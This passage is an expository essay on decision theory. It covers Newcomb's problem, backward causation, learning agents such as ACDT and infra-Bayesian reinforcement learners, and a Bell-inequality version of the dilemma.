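so it is the difference c − d that has to exceed the threshold. With R at 0.9, c at 0.002 and d at zero, one-boxing is better by $600. If d is 0.001, two-boxing is better by $200. An agent with no reason to favour either law should give them equal credence, as with the cup of tea that might destroy or save the universe, and then CDT recommends both boxes however large that shared credence is.

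The predictor's record gives a reason to set c above d. At a reliability of 0.9, each match between choice and contents is nine times as probable under the first law as under the opposite one, so five matches in a row multiply the ratio of c to d by about 59,000. The opposite law would remain plausible only if a strong common cause masked its effect, as the protective gene hid the harm of smoking. But an ordinary predictor, a simulation or cheating would produce the same record if it were accurate 90% of the time. The record can therefore justify a c much larger than d without raising c above 0.00125.

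The envelopes raise the same difficulty. Suppose the man has opened 60 of them after saying "Click!" and found no bills. If one envelope in five contained a bill regardless, the probability of this would be 0.8⁶⁰, or about 1 in 650,000. If he started with a credence of one in a million in the backward law and assigned the rest to coincidence, his credence in the law would rise to about 40%, well over the 4% he needs. But suppose he also allowed one chance in a thousand for an ordinary explanation he had overlooked, such as that he only feels like saying the word over envelopes that do not look like bills. That explanation fits the record just as well, so his credence in the backward law would be only 0.1%. The case for paying therefore depends mostly on Dummett's condition that the man has searched for an ordinary reason and found none. With these figures, the search would have to make an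 overlooked explanation nearly fifty times less likely for his credence in the law to reach 4%.

A better test would be for him to toss a coin before opening each envelope and say "Click!" only on heads. He would not need to look inside first, so he would have no known contents to try to defy. If he still found bills only after tails, his habits could not explain the pattern. He could check whether the correlation survives this test, though nobody has done so.

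Dummett also gives some evidence for the rule that causes come first. He imagines intelligent trees that can watch events but not act, in a world like ours running backwards. An apple forms in the soil around a pip, rolls along the ground, gathers speed and leaps up to attach itself to a branch of an apple tree. Such an event would look like an enormous coincidence among the movements of molecules if explained by what came before, but unremarkable if explained by what came after. In our world, explanation works the other way round, and Dummett thinks that even the trees could tell the difference. This supports a low c but hardly a c of zero, since the most fundamental physical laws do not distinguish the two directions of time, and some physicists and philosophers take backward influence seriously as an account of quantum correlations.

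### Price and Liu's dilemma

These calculations assume that the agent knows what it would mean for a choice to influence the contents. Price and Liu argue that this meaning is disputed. Two people might agree about every envelope, including the results of the coin test, and disagree only about whether saying "Click!" *causes* the absence of a bill. Dummett himself took different positions on this in 1954 and 1964. CDT recommends saying "Click!" if it is a cause and staying silent if it isn't. To choose between these views, CDT's defenders have to say what makes something a cause.

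They might define causation without mentioning rational action, for example by requiring that causes never come later than their effects. Price and Liu call this objectivism. It makes "Click!" causally idle by definition, but they would then have to explain why a rational person should care about causation in this sense. The man with the envelopes can accept the definition and still ask why he should give up a policy that seems to keep the bills away. Price and Liu think he could ask the same question about any other criterion if a reliable correlation failed to meet it but still seemed useful.

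Alternatively, defenders of CDT might define causation in terms of rational action, so that A causes B just when it makes sense, other things being equal, to do A in order to get B. Price and Liu call this subjectivism. It explains why causes matter to choice. But CDT then cannot help anyone decide whether to say "Click!", because they would have to know whether saying it is rational before they could know what it causes. Some other theory of rationality has to settle that, and Price and Liu expect it to be EDT.

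A defender of CDT may reply that if the man had kept quiet, the letter would still not have been a bill, and he would have been tuppence richer. Dummett discussed a similar claim in the 1980s, using a game in which a psychologist has put either £10 or £1,000 in each of two boxes. Smith opens both, receives £20 and says that he would have got only £10 by opening one. Jones replies that if Smith had opened only one, the psychologist would have put £1,000 in each. Dummett thought that Smith might be right about the ordinary use of such conditionals, but that this had no bearing on what it was rational to do. Price and Liu find this too hasty, because the ordinary use of "rational" may be tied to the ordinary use of the conditionals. They prefer to insist that Jones's conditional is a serious rival to Smith's. The usual method for assessing these conditionals does not settle the matter, because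 it holds everything before the act fixed and so assumes that the act cannot influence the past.

Price and Liu do not want to turn every correlation into a cause. Their imagined follower of EDT, Devi, asks in each case whether people who act as she does end up better off. In the smoking case they don't, because people who give up smoking only to lower their chance of cancer have the gene as often as if they had gone on smoking. They get cancer just as often and miss the pleasure of smoking. Devi therefore agrees that Fred should smoke if he is sure of the gene graph. In Newcomb's problem, both sides agree that one-boxers end up richer, so she proposes that the choice affects the contents of the opaque box. Defenders of CDT cannot simply stipulate that causation works normally, because she will ask what entitles them to assume this when one-boxers get rich.

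Her test requires deciding whom to compare. In Neal's Toronto game, two-boxers do better within each city, but one-boxers do better on average across many cities. Price and Liu argue that unclear cases in general are not counterexamples to Devi's method. But the figures in Neal's game are clear, and the two sides disagree about which of them matter.

### Crystal balls

Price and Liu support subjectivism with an analogy. Lewis held that objective chance by its nature guides credence. His Principal Principle requires an agent who knows that the chance of A is x to have a credence of x in A, unless she has what he called inadmissible evidence. A trustworthy crystal ball would supply such evidence. If it shows that a fair coin will land tails, the agent would be foolish to keep her credence in heads at one half and bet accordingly.

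The philosopher Ned Hall instead holds that if the crystal ball is reliable, the chance of tails is no longer one half, so the principle has no exceptions. Lewis and Hall agree about how to bet and differ only about what to call "chance". Price and Liu know of nobody who takes a third position, that because the coin is fair, the rational credence in heads is still one half whatever the crystal ball shows.

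They think two-boxers take exactly this third position about causation. The alternatives are to allow exceptions to CDT, as Lewis allows exceptions to his principle, or to hold that causation is strange in Newcomb's problem, as Hall holds that chance is strange in the crystal ball case. Dummett took the first option in 1954 and the second in 1964. On either view, the man should pay his tuppence and the player should take one box.

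In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) finds a tension in Lewis's work, since Lewis lets evidence from a crystal ball override chance but lets nothing override causal beliefs in Newcomb's problem. Price would take just one box only in the more "supernatural" versions of the problem, and sides with CDT in more realistic ones.

The crystal ball and the predictor's record give the agent different kinds of information, which weakens the analogy. She can learn from the crystal ball how the coin will land and use this without supposing that her bet affects the coin, but she can learn from the record only what the box probably contains *given* each choice. Price treats Newcomb problems as special cases of inadmissible evidence, in which the information is conditional on the act, but the dispute between EDT and CDT has always been over whether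 an agent may act on such information.

### Replies on behalf of objective causes

Lewis called decisions made with foreknowledge "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, argues that they raise no new problem for CDT, and that its defenders can give weight to a crystal ball's predictions without becoming subjectivists.

In one of Gallow's cases, a bet on a fair coin costs $50 and pays $150 on heads, for a net gain of $100 or a net loss of $50. An oracle who can see the future reports that the coin will land tails. If CDT used the coin's chances, the bet would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = $25, and CDT would recommend it despite the oracle. Nobody holds this position about chance. Gallow attributes the problem to the use of chances. The bet does not influence the coin, so the agent should treat the result as the same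 whether she bets or not. Since she knows the result is tails, betting is worth −$50 and CDT recommends refusing. The coin is still fair, and Gallow does not have to redefine chance or causation.

Another case is closer to Dummett's. Santa has left one present for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker to put on either present, and the oracle says that the one with the sticker will turn out to contain the toy. You are tempted to put the sticker on your own present. Gallow cites an argument by Roberts that doing so would cause Santa to have given you the toy, and adds that Price agrees with that conclusion.

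Gallow denies this, arguing that you control what you have reason to believe about the presents but not what is in them, and that the two are easy to confuse. To avoid the confusion, Gallow proposes considering the choice from the position of someone who knows more. Suppose that your sister is choosing whether to pay $90 to put the sticker on her own present, and that you can see what is in both presents. If hers contains the toy, she would be wasting $90 on something she already has. If it contains coal, paying would not change that.

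This is the same argument as the one from Schlesinger's adviser, and Devi has the same answer. "She would have the toy without paying" is one of the conditionals in dispute, and Gallow assumes the causal structure of the case. The reply does show that an objectivist need not ignore a crystal ball, which considerably weakens the comparison with chance, but it does not prove that the sticker has no influence.

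Foreknowledge also misleads people in the other direction. A pauper about to go into battle has a 10% chance of surviving without armour and a 90% chance with it, but the armour would cost his life savings. The oracle tells him that he will survive, but not that he will survive *whatever he does*, so he can't conclude that the armour is unnecessary. If he is going to buy it, it is probably what will save him. Gallow assigns a value of 1 to keeping the savings and 10 to surviving. Buying is then better under CDT if the pauper's credence that he will buy is above one fifth. Gallow considers it a fault in CDT that its advice depends on what the agent expects to do, but one already familiar from Death in Damascus.

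None of this explains why objective causes should guide choice. In *Deliberative Approach to Causation*, Fernandes accepts that an account of causation should explain why causation matters in practice, and starts from the connection between causing and manipulating. Fundamental physical laws describe whole patterns of events, while causal relations pick out which local changes are a means to others. An objectivist could build on this by counting one event as a cause of another if the two remain correlated when a coin toss or a radioactive source determines whether the first happens. This criterion does not mention rationality or the order of events, and it is clearly relevant to action because it separates what an act contributes from what led up to the act.

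On this criterion, "Click!" counts as a cause if bills still arrive only after tails, and CDT then agrees with Dummett that the man should pay his tuppence. If a predictor relies on psychology, its accuracy falls to about 50% when a radioactive source decides. The choice then doesn't count as a cause of the prediction, and CDT still recommends taking both boxes. Devi can ask why a test on random acts should govern deliberate ones, when people who deliberately take one box get rich. But she can no longer complain that the objectivist's notion of a cause has no evident connection with getting what one wants.

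A subjectivist might claim this criterion too. Peter Menzies and Price had earlier defended an "agency theory", which holds that the notions of cause and effect depend on our ability to intervene. James Woodward, who also explains causation through interventions, criticised it. Price replies that the two accounts differ less than Woodward believes, and that the subjective element remains.

After the coin test, the only remaining alternative to backward influence is an earlier event that fixed both how the coin would land and what the sender would post. Bills would arrive only after tails on either hypothesis, so the man would have to divide his credence between the two on grounds other than what he finds in the envelopes. Under CDT, he should pay if his credence in backward influence is more than about 4%.

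## Repeated play: agents that learn the causal structure

A player who faces the same predictor repeatedly can try both acts, see what is in the opaque box each time, and revise her beliefs about why the predictor succeeds.

Cavalcanti argues that this experience cannot change what CDT recommends to the player. The player starts with a common-cause story, in which something about her influences both her choices and the forecasts. As she plays, she updates her credence in the million given each act, and comes to expect it when she takes one box. But her story already predicted that correlation, so observing it gives her no reason to revise the story. She can take both boxes every morning for years, find the opaque box nearly always empty, agree that one-boxers get rich, and still have no causal reason to change. Cavalcanti considers this a difficulty for CDT. She allows one exception: the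 player must revise her story if she finds evidence incompatible with it.

### When the stories predict different things

If the common-cause story and a story on which her choice influences the contents both imply that choice and contents match 90% of the time, then any record of her ordinary choices is equally probable under both. By Bayes' rule, the record doesn't change her odds between the two stories. Cavalcanti is right about such a record, however long it is.

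The player can make the likelihoods differ, though, by letting a coin decide after the predictor has filled the box. As with the radioactive source, the common-cause story then predicts matches in only half of the rounds, while the influence story still predicts 90%. If 18 of 20 rounds match, the record is

(0.9¹⁸ × 0.1²) / 0.5²⁰ ≈ 1,574

times as probable under the influence story. A credence of one in a million in influence would rise to about 0.16%. That is already above 0.125%, the point at which CDT recommends one-boxing if the influence is 90% reliable.

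CDT can give her a reason to run this test. If her choice has no influence, 20 coin-decided rounds cost her about $10,000, because she gives up $1,000 whenever the coin makes her take one box. If her choice does have influence, she gains $799,000 in every later round by switching to one box. With 1,000 rounds still to come and a credence of 1 in 10,000 that her choice has influence, the expected gain is about $76,000, which exceeds the cost even allowing for the occasional misleading result. Someone who plays only once has no later rounds in which to use what she learns.

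Repetition also creates an ordinary causal reason to take one box. If the predictor forecasts that she will do whatever she did yesterday, one-boxing today puts a million in tomorrow's box, and CDT recommends it on every day but the last. If she mostly repeats her choices, her record will look the same as if each choice influenced that same day's box. She can use the coin to tell these possibilities apart too, since today's toss is unrelated to yesterday's.

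### An agent that draws extra arrows

*ACDT*, an online forum post, proposes a version of CDT for agents that learn in this way. The agent starts with a causal graph and deletes every arrow into its decision, as in ordinary CDT. It then considers candidate graphs that add arrows from the decision to any other variables, including the earlier prediction. The agent tries its options, learns which graph best predicts what follows, and chooses the act with the best consequences according to that graph.

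The post gives no formula for the learning step, but the agent could use Bayes' rule and average over graphs as Fred did. Suppose its credence in an arrow from decision to prediction starts at 1 in 5,000. The contents match the choice 90% of the time if the arrow exists, and 50% of the time if it doesn't, because the box is then full half the time whatever the agent does. Each match multiplies the odds on the arrow by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each mismatch multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

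| Round | Act | Opaque box | Credence in the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.020% |
| 1 | One box | Full | 0.036% |
| 2 | Both | Empty | 0.065% |
| 3 | One box | Empty | 0.013% |
| 4 | Both | Empty | 0.023% |
| 5 | One box | Full | 0.042% |
| 6 | Both | Empty | 0.076% |
| 7 | One box | Full | 0.136% |

After the seventh round, the credence is above 0.125% and the agent should take one box. Thirteen more matches would bring the credence to about 74%.

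This apparent refutation of Cavalcanti depends on which graph the agent compares with the one containing the new arrow. Once the agent has deleted the arrows into its decision, the graph without the new arrow implies that choice and contents are unrelated, so every match is evidence against it. The original graph, which keeps the common cause, predicts the matches as well as the graph with the new arrow does. If the agent had used the original graph for the comparison, the seven rounds would have left the credence at 0.020%.

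The agent learns quickly because it treats its own past choices as interventions. This is correct if it chose by tossing a coin. If it alternated, as in the table, a predictor who had noticed the pattern could produce the same record without any influence from the choice. A follower of CDT can't easily object to the agent's assumption, since CDT also treats a choice as an intervention when it evaluates the options. The post defends the extra arrows similarly, arguing that adding them may look arbitrary but deleting the others was arbitrary too.

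An agent that never revises its causal graph can keep losing indefinitely. In one repeated game, the agent says "zero" or "one" and receives 3 if a predictor guessed wrong, but loses 1 if the predictor guessed right. An agent that assumes the guess is independent of its choice picks whichever number it thinks the predictor is less likely to have guessed, so it expects to gain at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 per round. Against a near-perfect predictor, it loses 1 in nearly every round but keeps playing because it still expects to gain. According to the post, an ACDT agent would learn after a few rounds that its graph needs an arrow between its choice and the guess, and would stop playing.

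ACDT has trouble where feedback is missing or indirect. To learn from other players, the agent must first learn that similar agents' results are evidence about its own causal graph. If the money went to a charity whose accounts the agent never saw, the agent could not test the arrow. In the comments on the post, its author also worried about a commenter's similar proposal, in which the agent learns its whole model of the world from experience. Once such an agent understood ordinary causation, it might spend a lot of effort searching for the causal link between its choice and the money.

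### The letter about termites

Extra arrows can also mislead. In XOR blackmail, a woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. She then receives the letter, which the predictor sends only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she will not.

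Under EDT she should pay, because paying means that the house is sound. Under CDT she should refuse, because her choice does not affect whether there are termites. *ACDT* agrees with CDT but acknowledges that its own agent may need more evidence to reach that answer. The agent has to consider an arrow from its decision to the termites as well as one from its decision to the letter. The letters it receives do not distinguish the two, because whenever one arrives, the house is sound if the agent pays and has termites if it refuses.

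The useful evidence comes from the times when no letter arrives. Suppose that one rumour in a hundred is true and that the agent must adopt a single rule for all letters.

| | Always pay | Always refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Letters per 1,000 rumours | 990 | 10 |
| Infested houses | 10 | 10 |
| Total cost | $10,990,000 | $10,000,000 |

Paying changes how often the letter arrives but not how many houses have termites, so it costs an extra $990 per rumour on average. Suppose the agent gives some credence to a graph in which being someone who pays always prevents termites. If that graph is right, always paying costs only $1,000 per rumour, so the agent should adopt that rule if its credence in the graph is above about 10%. It will then keep paying until it finds termites in a house it received no letter about, which takes 100 rumours and costs an extra $99,000 on average. An ordinary CDT agent avoids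 this cost because it is sure from the start that paying does not affect termites.

The post considers avoiding this cost by allowing new arrows only to variables that influenced the decision in the original graph. The termites did not influence it, so the agent would never pay. The post favors the unrestricted version because it can represent more ways the world might work. That flexibility helps only if the agent starts with sensible credences about which arrows are likely.

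### A causal belief or EDT under another name

One commenter on the post would rather accept a non-causal decision theory than believe that a choice changes an earlier prediction. If an agent adds a causal arrow wherever its choices correlate with something, its "causal" probabilities will come to equal its conditional ones. Cavalcanti notes that CDT and EDT would then tend to agree in the long run, and that Price has defended a view of causation that has this result.

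Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, shows that an agent ends up following EDT if it meets a series of similar Newcomb-style problems and repeats the actions that were followed by high rewards. The agent needs no causal graph, and it cannot check what would have happened had it acted otherwise, since nobody observes the outcomes of actions not taken.

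ACDT can still differ from EDT, as the letter example shows. With enough experience, the ACDT agent refuses to pay, although paying remains good news for anyone who holds the letter. In Newcomb's problem, whether the two theories differ depends on how the agent learned its arrow. If the arrow still holds in rounds where a coin decides the choice, it supports a prediction that the common-cause story gets wrong, and belief in it can reasonably be called causal. An arrow learned only from ordinary choices adds no prediction to the common-cause story, so an agent that one-boxes because of it is effectively following EDT.

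### One graph, several questions

An arrow into the prediction might also start from something other than the act. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) pair each variable in a causal graph with a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the first behaves. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, such as "always take one box". In their graph of Newcomb's problem, the rule influences the act and, through the predictor's method, the prediction, but no arrow runs from the act to the prediction. The act and the prediction determine the payoff.

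Decision theories calculate different expected payoffs from this graph. EDT uses the expected payoff given the act, E[U | D = d], where U is the payoff and D the act. Learning the act reveals the rule, which reveals the prediction, so EDT recommends one box. CDT uses the expected payoff under an intervention on the act, E[U | do(D = d)]. This cuts the arrow from rule to act, so the prediction doesn't change and CDT recommends both boxes. Functional decision theory (FDT) has an agent choose how every instance of its decision procedure should behave. It uses the expected payoff under an intervention on the rule, which changes both act and prediction, and it recommends one box.

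| Theory | What it varies | How to collect the data |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Nothing; it conditions on the act | Watch similar agents choose |
| CDT | The act | Assign acts at random, without the predictor foreseeing them |
| FDT | The rule, wherever it operates | No known general method |

The same player could therefore run two different experiments. If she tosses her coin after the prediction, she tests whether her act influences the contents. If she tosses it before the prediction and adopts the rule it selects, a predictor who can read her rule will keep matching her acts without any backward influence. An ACDT agent that ignored the timing might mistake the influence of its rule for an influence of its act.

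In Sjölander's model, the corresponding arrow runs from the agent's decision theory to the prediction. A policy-maker decides whether to teach everyone CDT or EDT, and the predictor is accurate enough that followers of EDT take one box. If teaching CDT instead of EDT raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast by more than 0.001, the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, people taught EDT end up richer. Otherwise, people taught CDT do. This result concerns the effects of teaching, so a follower of CDT can accept it and still take both boxes once the prediction is made.

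FDT relies on a hypothetical change that is harder to test. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma. Changing the rule in one physical copy leaves the other unchanged, but an FDT agent considers what would happen if the program itself produced a different rule, which would change both. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an agent could discover the effects of such a change.

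### What trial and error teaches a program

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different acts and uses the rewards to improve its policy, the probabilities with which it chooses each act. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that estimate the value of each act and increasingly favour the act with the highest estimate. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the program's policy but not how each random choice will turn out. One-boxing gives a reward of 10 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and 0 otherwise, and two-boxing gives 5 more in either case.

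If the program one-boxes with probability 0.8, the predictor forecasts one box with the same probability. One-boxing then averages 8 and two-boxing 13, so the program shifts towards two-boxing. As it does, the predictor forecasts one box less often, which lowers both averages, but two-boxing remains better by 5. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program keeps exploring, estimates its rewards accurately and settles on a policy, every act it still takes must be optimal given that policy. In this game, the only policy that meets this condition is always taking both boxes, which earns 5 per round. Always taking one box would earn 10.

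When the program randomises in ways the predictor cannot foresee, it in effect runs trials on its own acts and correctly learns that they do not influence the prediction, but it does not learn what effect its policy has. Learners that assign values to whole policies usually settle on the policy EDT ranks highest. The outcome also changes if the predictor forecasts each act with fixed accuracy and the program cannot randomise unpredictably, because one-boxing then earns more if the predictor is accurate enough. In an earlier experiment with Newcomb's problem, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) found that unmodified learning algorithms settled on the solution with the highest expected utility.

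### An infra-Bayesian agent

A Bayesian learner has to assign probabilities to its hypotheses, which is difficult when no evidence supports any particular numbers. Infra-Bayesianism lets an agent leave some of them without probabilities. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those hypotheses. Suppose one slot machine pays out with probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent plays the second, because its worst case is 0.4 rather than 0.3.

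Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working agent of this kind. It stores each hypothesis as a probability distribution μ over possible histories, with a weight λ and an offset b, and values a policy under that hypothesis at

λ × (expected reward under μ) + b

When the agent observes something, it discards the histories that the observation rules out but adds their expected reward to b. For example, if a hypothesis gave probability 0.75 to histories worth 4 on average and the agent rules them out, b rises by 3. The agent then rescales all its hypotheses together. Because b includes the reward from discarded histories, a plan that was best at the start remains best later. Without that reward, the plan might not remain best for an agent that judges by worst cases. With a single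 hypothesis, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule, and in four test environments the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 1. The agent considers a range of policies, each of which takes one box with some probability p. A predictor of reliability R reads the policy and forecasts one box with probability p(2R − 1) + (1 − R). The expected reward is therefore

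10 × [p(2R − 1) + (1 − R)] + (1 − p)

The expected reward increases with p when R is above 0.55 and decreases when R is below 0.55. At R = 0.9, always taking one box earns 9 on average and always taking both earns 2. The simulated agent chose the better policy on each side of the threshold and earned the corresponding reward, averaged over 1,000 episodes.

Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's reliability and the fact that the forecast depends on its policy, and they state that there is nothing to learn in this setting. They simulated only the infra-Bayesian agent on Newcomb's problem, and argued from theory that CDT would take both boxes and EDT would take one. Lewis's formula gives the same threshold of 0.55 for EDT with these prizes. The agent does better than CDT because it evaluates policies that the predictor can read. The worst-case rule contributes nothing,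 because the agent has only one hypothesis.

The agent did learn in a different experiment with two slot machines, where the better machine sometimes carried a small risk of losing 1,000. When 99% of the environments were risky, a Bayesian learner that started with a credence of only 1% in risk had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian with accurate starting credences did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of the environments were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median shortfall from the best policy of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a well-informed Bayesian.

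Caution would also matter in Newcomb's problem if the agent did not know the causal structure. Suppose it considered two hypotheses without assigning them probabilities: a 90% reliable predictor reads its policy, or the opaque box is empty whatever it does. Always taking one box earns 9 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, while always taking both earns 2 and 1. Mixing the two acts cannot guarantee more than 1, so a cautious agent would take both boxes. It would then find the opaque box empty in most rounds under the first hypothesis and in every round under the second. As long as it gave neither hypothesis a probability, it would have no reason to try taking one box to learn more.

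## Cavalcanti's marble boxes: a bet on entangled particles

In the repeated games, a player could tell some rival causal stories apart by flipping a coin to make her choice. Cavalcanti describes a bet where this would not help, because the rival stories imply all the same observations, even when she chooses by coin flip. The bet uses entangled particles, but Cavalcanti first presents it as a game with marbles.

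### The game

Alice is in a room in Amsterdam with a long row of numbered boxes, each with a red button and a green button. When she presses a button, the box releases a marble of that colour marked +1 or −1, and after that its buttons do nothing. Bob, a game-show host, has a matching row of boxes in Brisbane. Alice's friend Charlie is with him and presses buttons at random, at the same moments Alice presses hers.

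Bob pairs up the marbles from boxes with the same number and multiplies the two marks. The product is +1 if the marks match and −1 if they differ. He averages the products separately for each combination of colours, with Alice's colour first, and calculates a score:

F = (red, red) + (red, green) + (green, red) − (green, green)

The score F is high only if the marks usually differ when both marbles are green and usually match otherwise. Alice wins $1,000,000 if F is above 2.8 and nothing otherwise. She can also take $1,000 instead of playing. She has watched the show many times, and almost everyone who plays wins the million.

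### Why fixed marks cannot score more than 2

Suppose that every box already contains a red marble and a green marble with their marks on them. In one pair of boxes, let a and a′ be the marks on Alice's red and green marbles, and b and b′ the marks on Charlie's. The four products, combined as in Bob's formula, give

ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ = a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′)

If b and b′ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. So the total is always 2 or −2, and its average over all the pairs of boxes cannot exceed 2.

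If all four marbles are marked +1, for example, three of the four colour combinations give the product that a high score needs, but green with green does not. No matter how the marbles are marked, at least one combination gives the wrong product. Players who press at random will therefore get the right product at most 75% of the time, but a score of 2.8 requires 85%.

This reasoning assumes that the marks are independent of the buttons. Each pair of boxes reveals only one of its four products, so Bob estimates each average from a different part of the row. If the marks depended on which buttons the players would press, the wrong combinations might never come up, and F could be as high as 4.

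Bob says that all the boxes came from a single source, which marked the marbles to suit the buttons that Alice and Charlie would later press. Alice objects that they could look inside the boxes and then press different buttons. Bob replies that opening a box destroys its marbles, and that pressing one button destroys the other marble, so nobody can find out what the source predicted. He adds that the limit of 2 would also apply if each box marked its marble only after someone pressed a button, because no signal could travel between Amsterdam and Brisbane in time.

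Alice believes Bob and follows CDT. On his account, her buttons do not influence the marks, so she uses the same credences about the marks whichever buttons she considers pressing. Her causal expectation of F is then at most 2. She takes the $1,000, although she expects she would have won the million if she had played.

Cavalcanti compares this with a version of Newcomb's problem that has a million closed boxes. Alice may pick one of them, and may also take an open box containing $1,000. If the predictor forecast that she would leave the open box, it put $1,000,000 in the closed box it expected her to pick. Otherwise it put the money in a randomly chosen closed box. If she picks only box 3679 and finds the million, she will not think her choice put it there. Under CDT, her probability of picking the right box is one in a million, so a closed box has an expected value of $1 and she should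 take the $1,000 as well.

### Playing the game with photons

To run the game in a laboratory, physicists replace each pair of boxes with a pair of entangled photons. Pressing a button corresponds to measuring a photon's polarisation, the direction in which the light vibrates, at one of two angles. Each measurement has two possible results, which correspond to the marks. For a suitable pair of photons, quantum mechanics predicts that the product of the two results will average cos 2θ, where θ is the angle between the two settings.

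*Tackling Loopholes in Experimental Tests of Bell's Inequality* (2020) gives the best settings as 0° and 45° for one photon and 22.5° and 67.5° for the other. Alice's red button can stand for 45° and her green button for 0°, while Charlie's red button stands for 22.5° and his green button for 67.5°. Three of the four button combinations then have settings 22.5° apart, and each gives an average product of 0.707. The settings for green with green are 67.5° apart, which gives −0.707. The score is therefore 4 × 0.707 = 2√2, or about 2.828, which is the highest that quantum mechanics allows. The product is right for 85.4% of pairs.

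The limit of 2 is called the Bell-CHSH inequality. John Bell proved the first result of this kind in 1964. As *The road of quantum entanglement* (2026) explains, his version assumed perfect correlations, which no real apparatus produces, and in 1969 John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt found a version that experimenters could test.

*EPR Paradox, Bell Inequalities and Peculiarities of Quantum Correlations* (2025) recounts the first test, which Clauser and Stuart Freedman carried out in 1972. They found a violation of the limit, but left two loopholes. A signal might have passed between the two sides, and their detectors missed most of the photons. Alain Aspect and colleagues later addressed the first loophole by switching the settings faster than light could cross the apparatus. The second loophole matters because prearranged results could exceed the limit if photons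 tended to go undetected at unfavourable settings, as though a box jammed whenever its marble would have spoiled the score. Three later experiments closed both loopholes, and *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026) reports that all three found a violation.

The best-known violations are well below 2.8, but Poh, Joshi and colleagues (2015), in *Approaching Tsirelson's bound in a photon pair experiment*, measured a score of 2.82759 ± 0.00051 from 33 million photon pairs. Their detectors registered only about 40% of the photons that reached them, so they had to assume the detected photons were a fair sample. Bob could avoid this assumption by using a loophole-free apparatus and a lower winning score, since any score clearly above 2 would serve his purpose.

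He also needs enough boxes to make luck unimportant. With 10,000 pairs, an ideal quantum score would fall below 2.8 by chance about one time in six. With 200,000 pairs, this would happen three or four times in a million, and marks fixed independently of the buttons would practically never score above 2.8. The calculations below assume 200,000 pairs.

### The match between CDT and local hidden variables

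Bell's result concerns theories with local hidden variables. A hidden variable is a fact about the particles or their past that quantum mechanics leaves out and that helps to determine the results. Let λ stand for all such facts, A and B for the buttons that Alice and Charlie press, and x and y for the marks on their marbles. A local hidden-variable theory gives the probability of each pair of marks as

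P(x, y | A, B) = Σ P(λ) × P(x | A, λ) × P(y | B, λ)

where the sum runs over all the possible values of λ. The formula combines two assumptions. The first, statistical independence, is that λ has the same probabilities whichever buttons the players press. The second, local causality, is that given λ, each mark depends only on the button pressed at its own end. The limit of 2 follows from these two assumptions.

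Cavalcanti shows that CDT's causal probabilities have the same form if neither player can influence the other's marble:

P_c(x, y | A, B) = Σ P(K) × P(x | A, K) × P(y | B, K)

Here K is a dependency hypothesis, and its weight P(K) does not depend on the buttons. This corresponds to statistical independence. CDT also assumes that, given K, an act makes no difference to anything outside its influence, which corresponds to local causality. The mathematics is identical, so CDT's expected F is at most 2.

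The two formulas serve different purposes. A physicist who proposes a local hidden-variable theory is predicting what people will observe, and experiments have refuted that prediction. A follower of CDT uses the second formula only to choose. Alice can be sure Bob will announce a score of about 2.828 if she plays, and still use causal probabilities that imply a score of 2 or less. Similarly, a two-boxer can be sure one-boxers will find the million. Alice's expected score under CDT therefore depends on whether she thinks her buttons influence the marks.

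### Four causal hypotheses

Bell's theorem does not determine which of its assumptions is false. In *A Heptalemma for Quantum Mechanics*, DeBrota and List (2025) write that the field has no consensus and that different interpretations of quantum mechanics give up different assumptions. Cavalcanti considers four causal hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Explanation of the correlations | Expected F under CDT, according to Cavalcanti |
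|---|---|---|
| Acausal correlation | They have no causal explanation | At most 2 |
| Non-local causation | One side influences the other faster than light | 2.828 |
| Superdeterminism | An earlier common cause fixes both the buttons and the marks | At most 2 |
| Backward causation | The buttons influence the particles' earlier state | 2.828 |

The de Broglie–Bohm theory is the standard example of non-local causation. In this theory, particles always have definite positions, and how each one moves depends on where all the others are, however distant. Alice's button can therefore affect Charlie's marble, and CDT can use the quantum probabilities.

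In a model that the physicist Olivier Costa de Beauregard proposed in 1976, causation can run backward in time. *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (Waegell and McQueen, 2025) describes the model's causal chain as running from the source to Alice's measurement, back in time to the source, and then forward to Bob's measurement. Alice's result determines the state in which Bob's particle leaves the source. No single link has to be faster than light, and CDT again uses the quantum probabilities.

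Superdeterminism is the hypothesis closest to the story that Bob tells Alice. Waegell and McQueen illustrate it with imaginary goblins. In one version, goblins decide the particles' hidden properties and also tamper with the experimenters' brains or random-number generators, so that nobody chooses settings for which those properties would give the wrong results. In another, the goblins leave the experimenters alone, predict the settings from whatever will determine them, and prepare the particles to match. These goblins play the same role as the predictor in Newcomb's problem. The choice of setting doesn't influence the particles in either version, so CDT requires the agent to ignore the correlation between the two.

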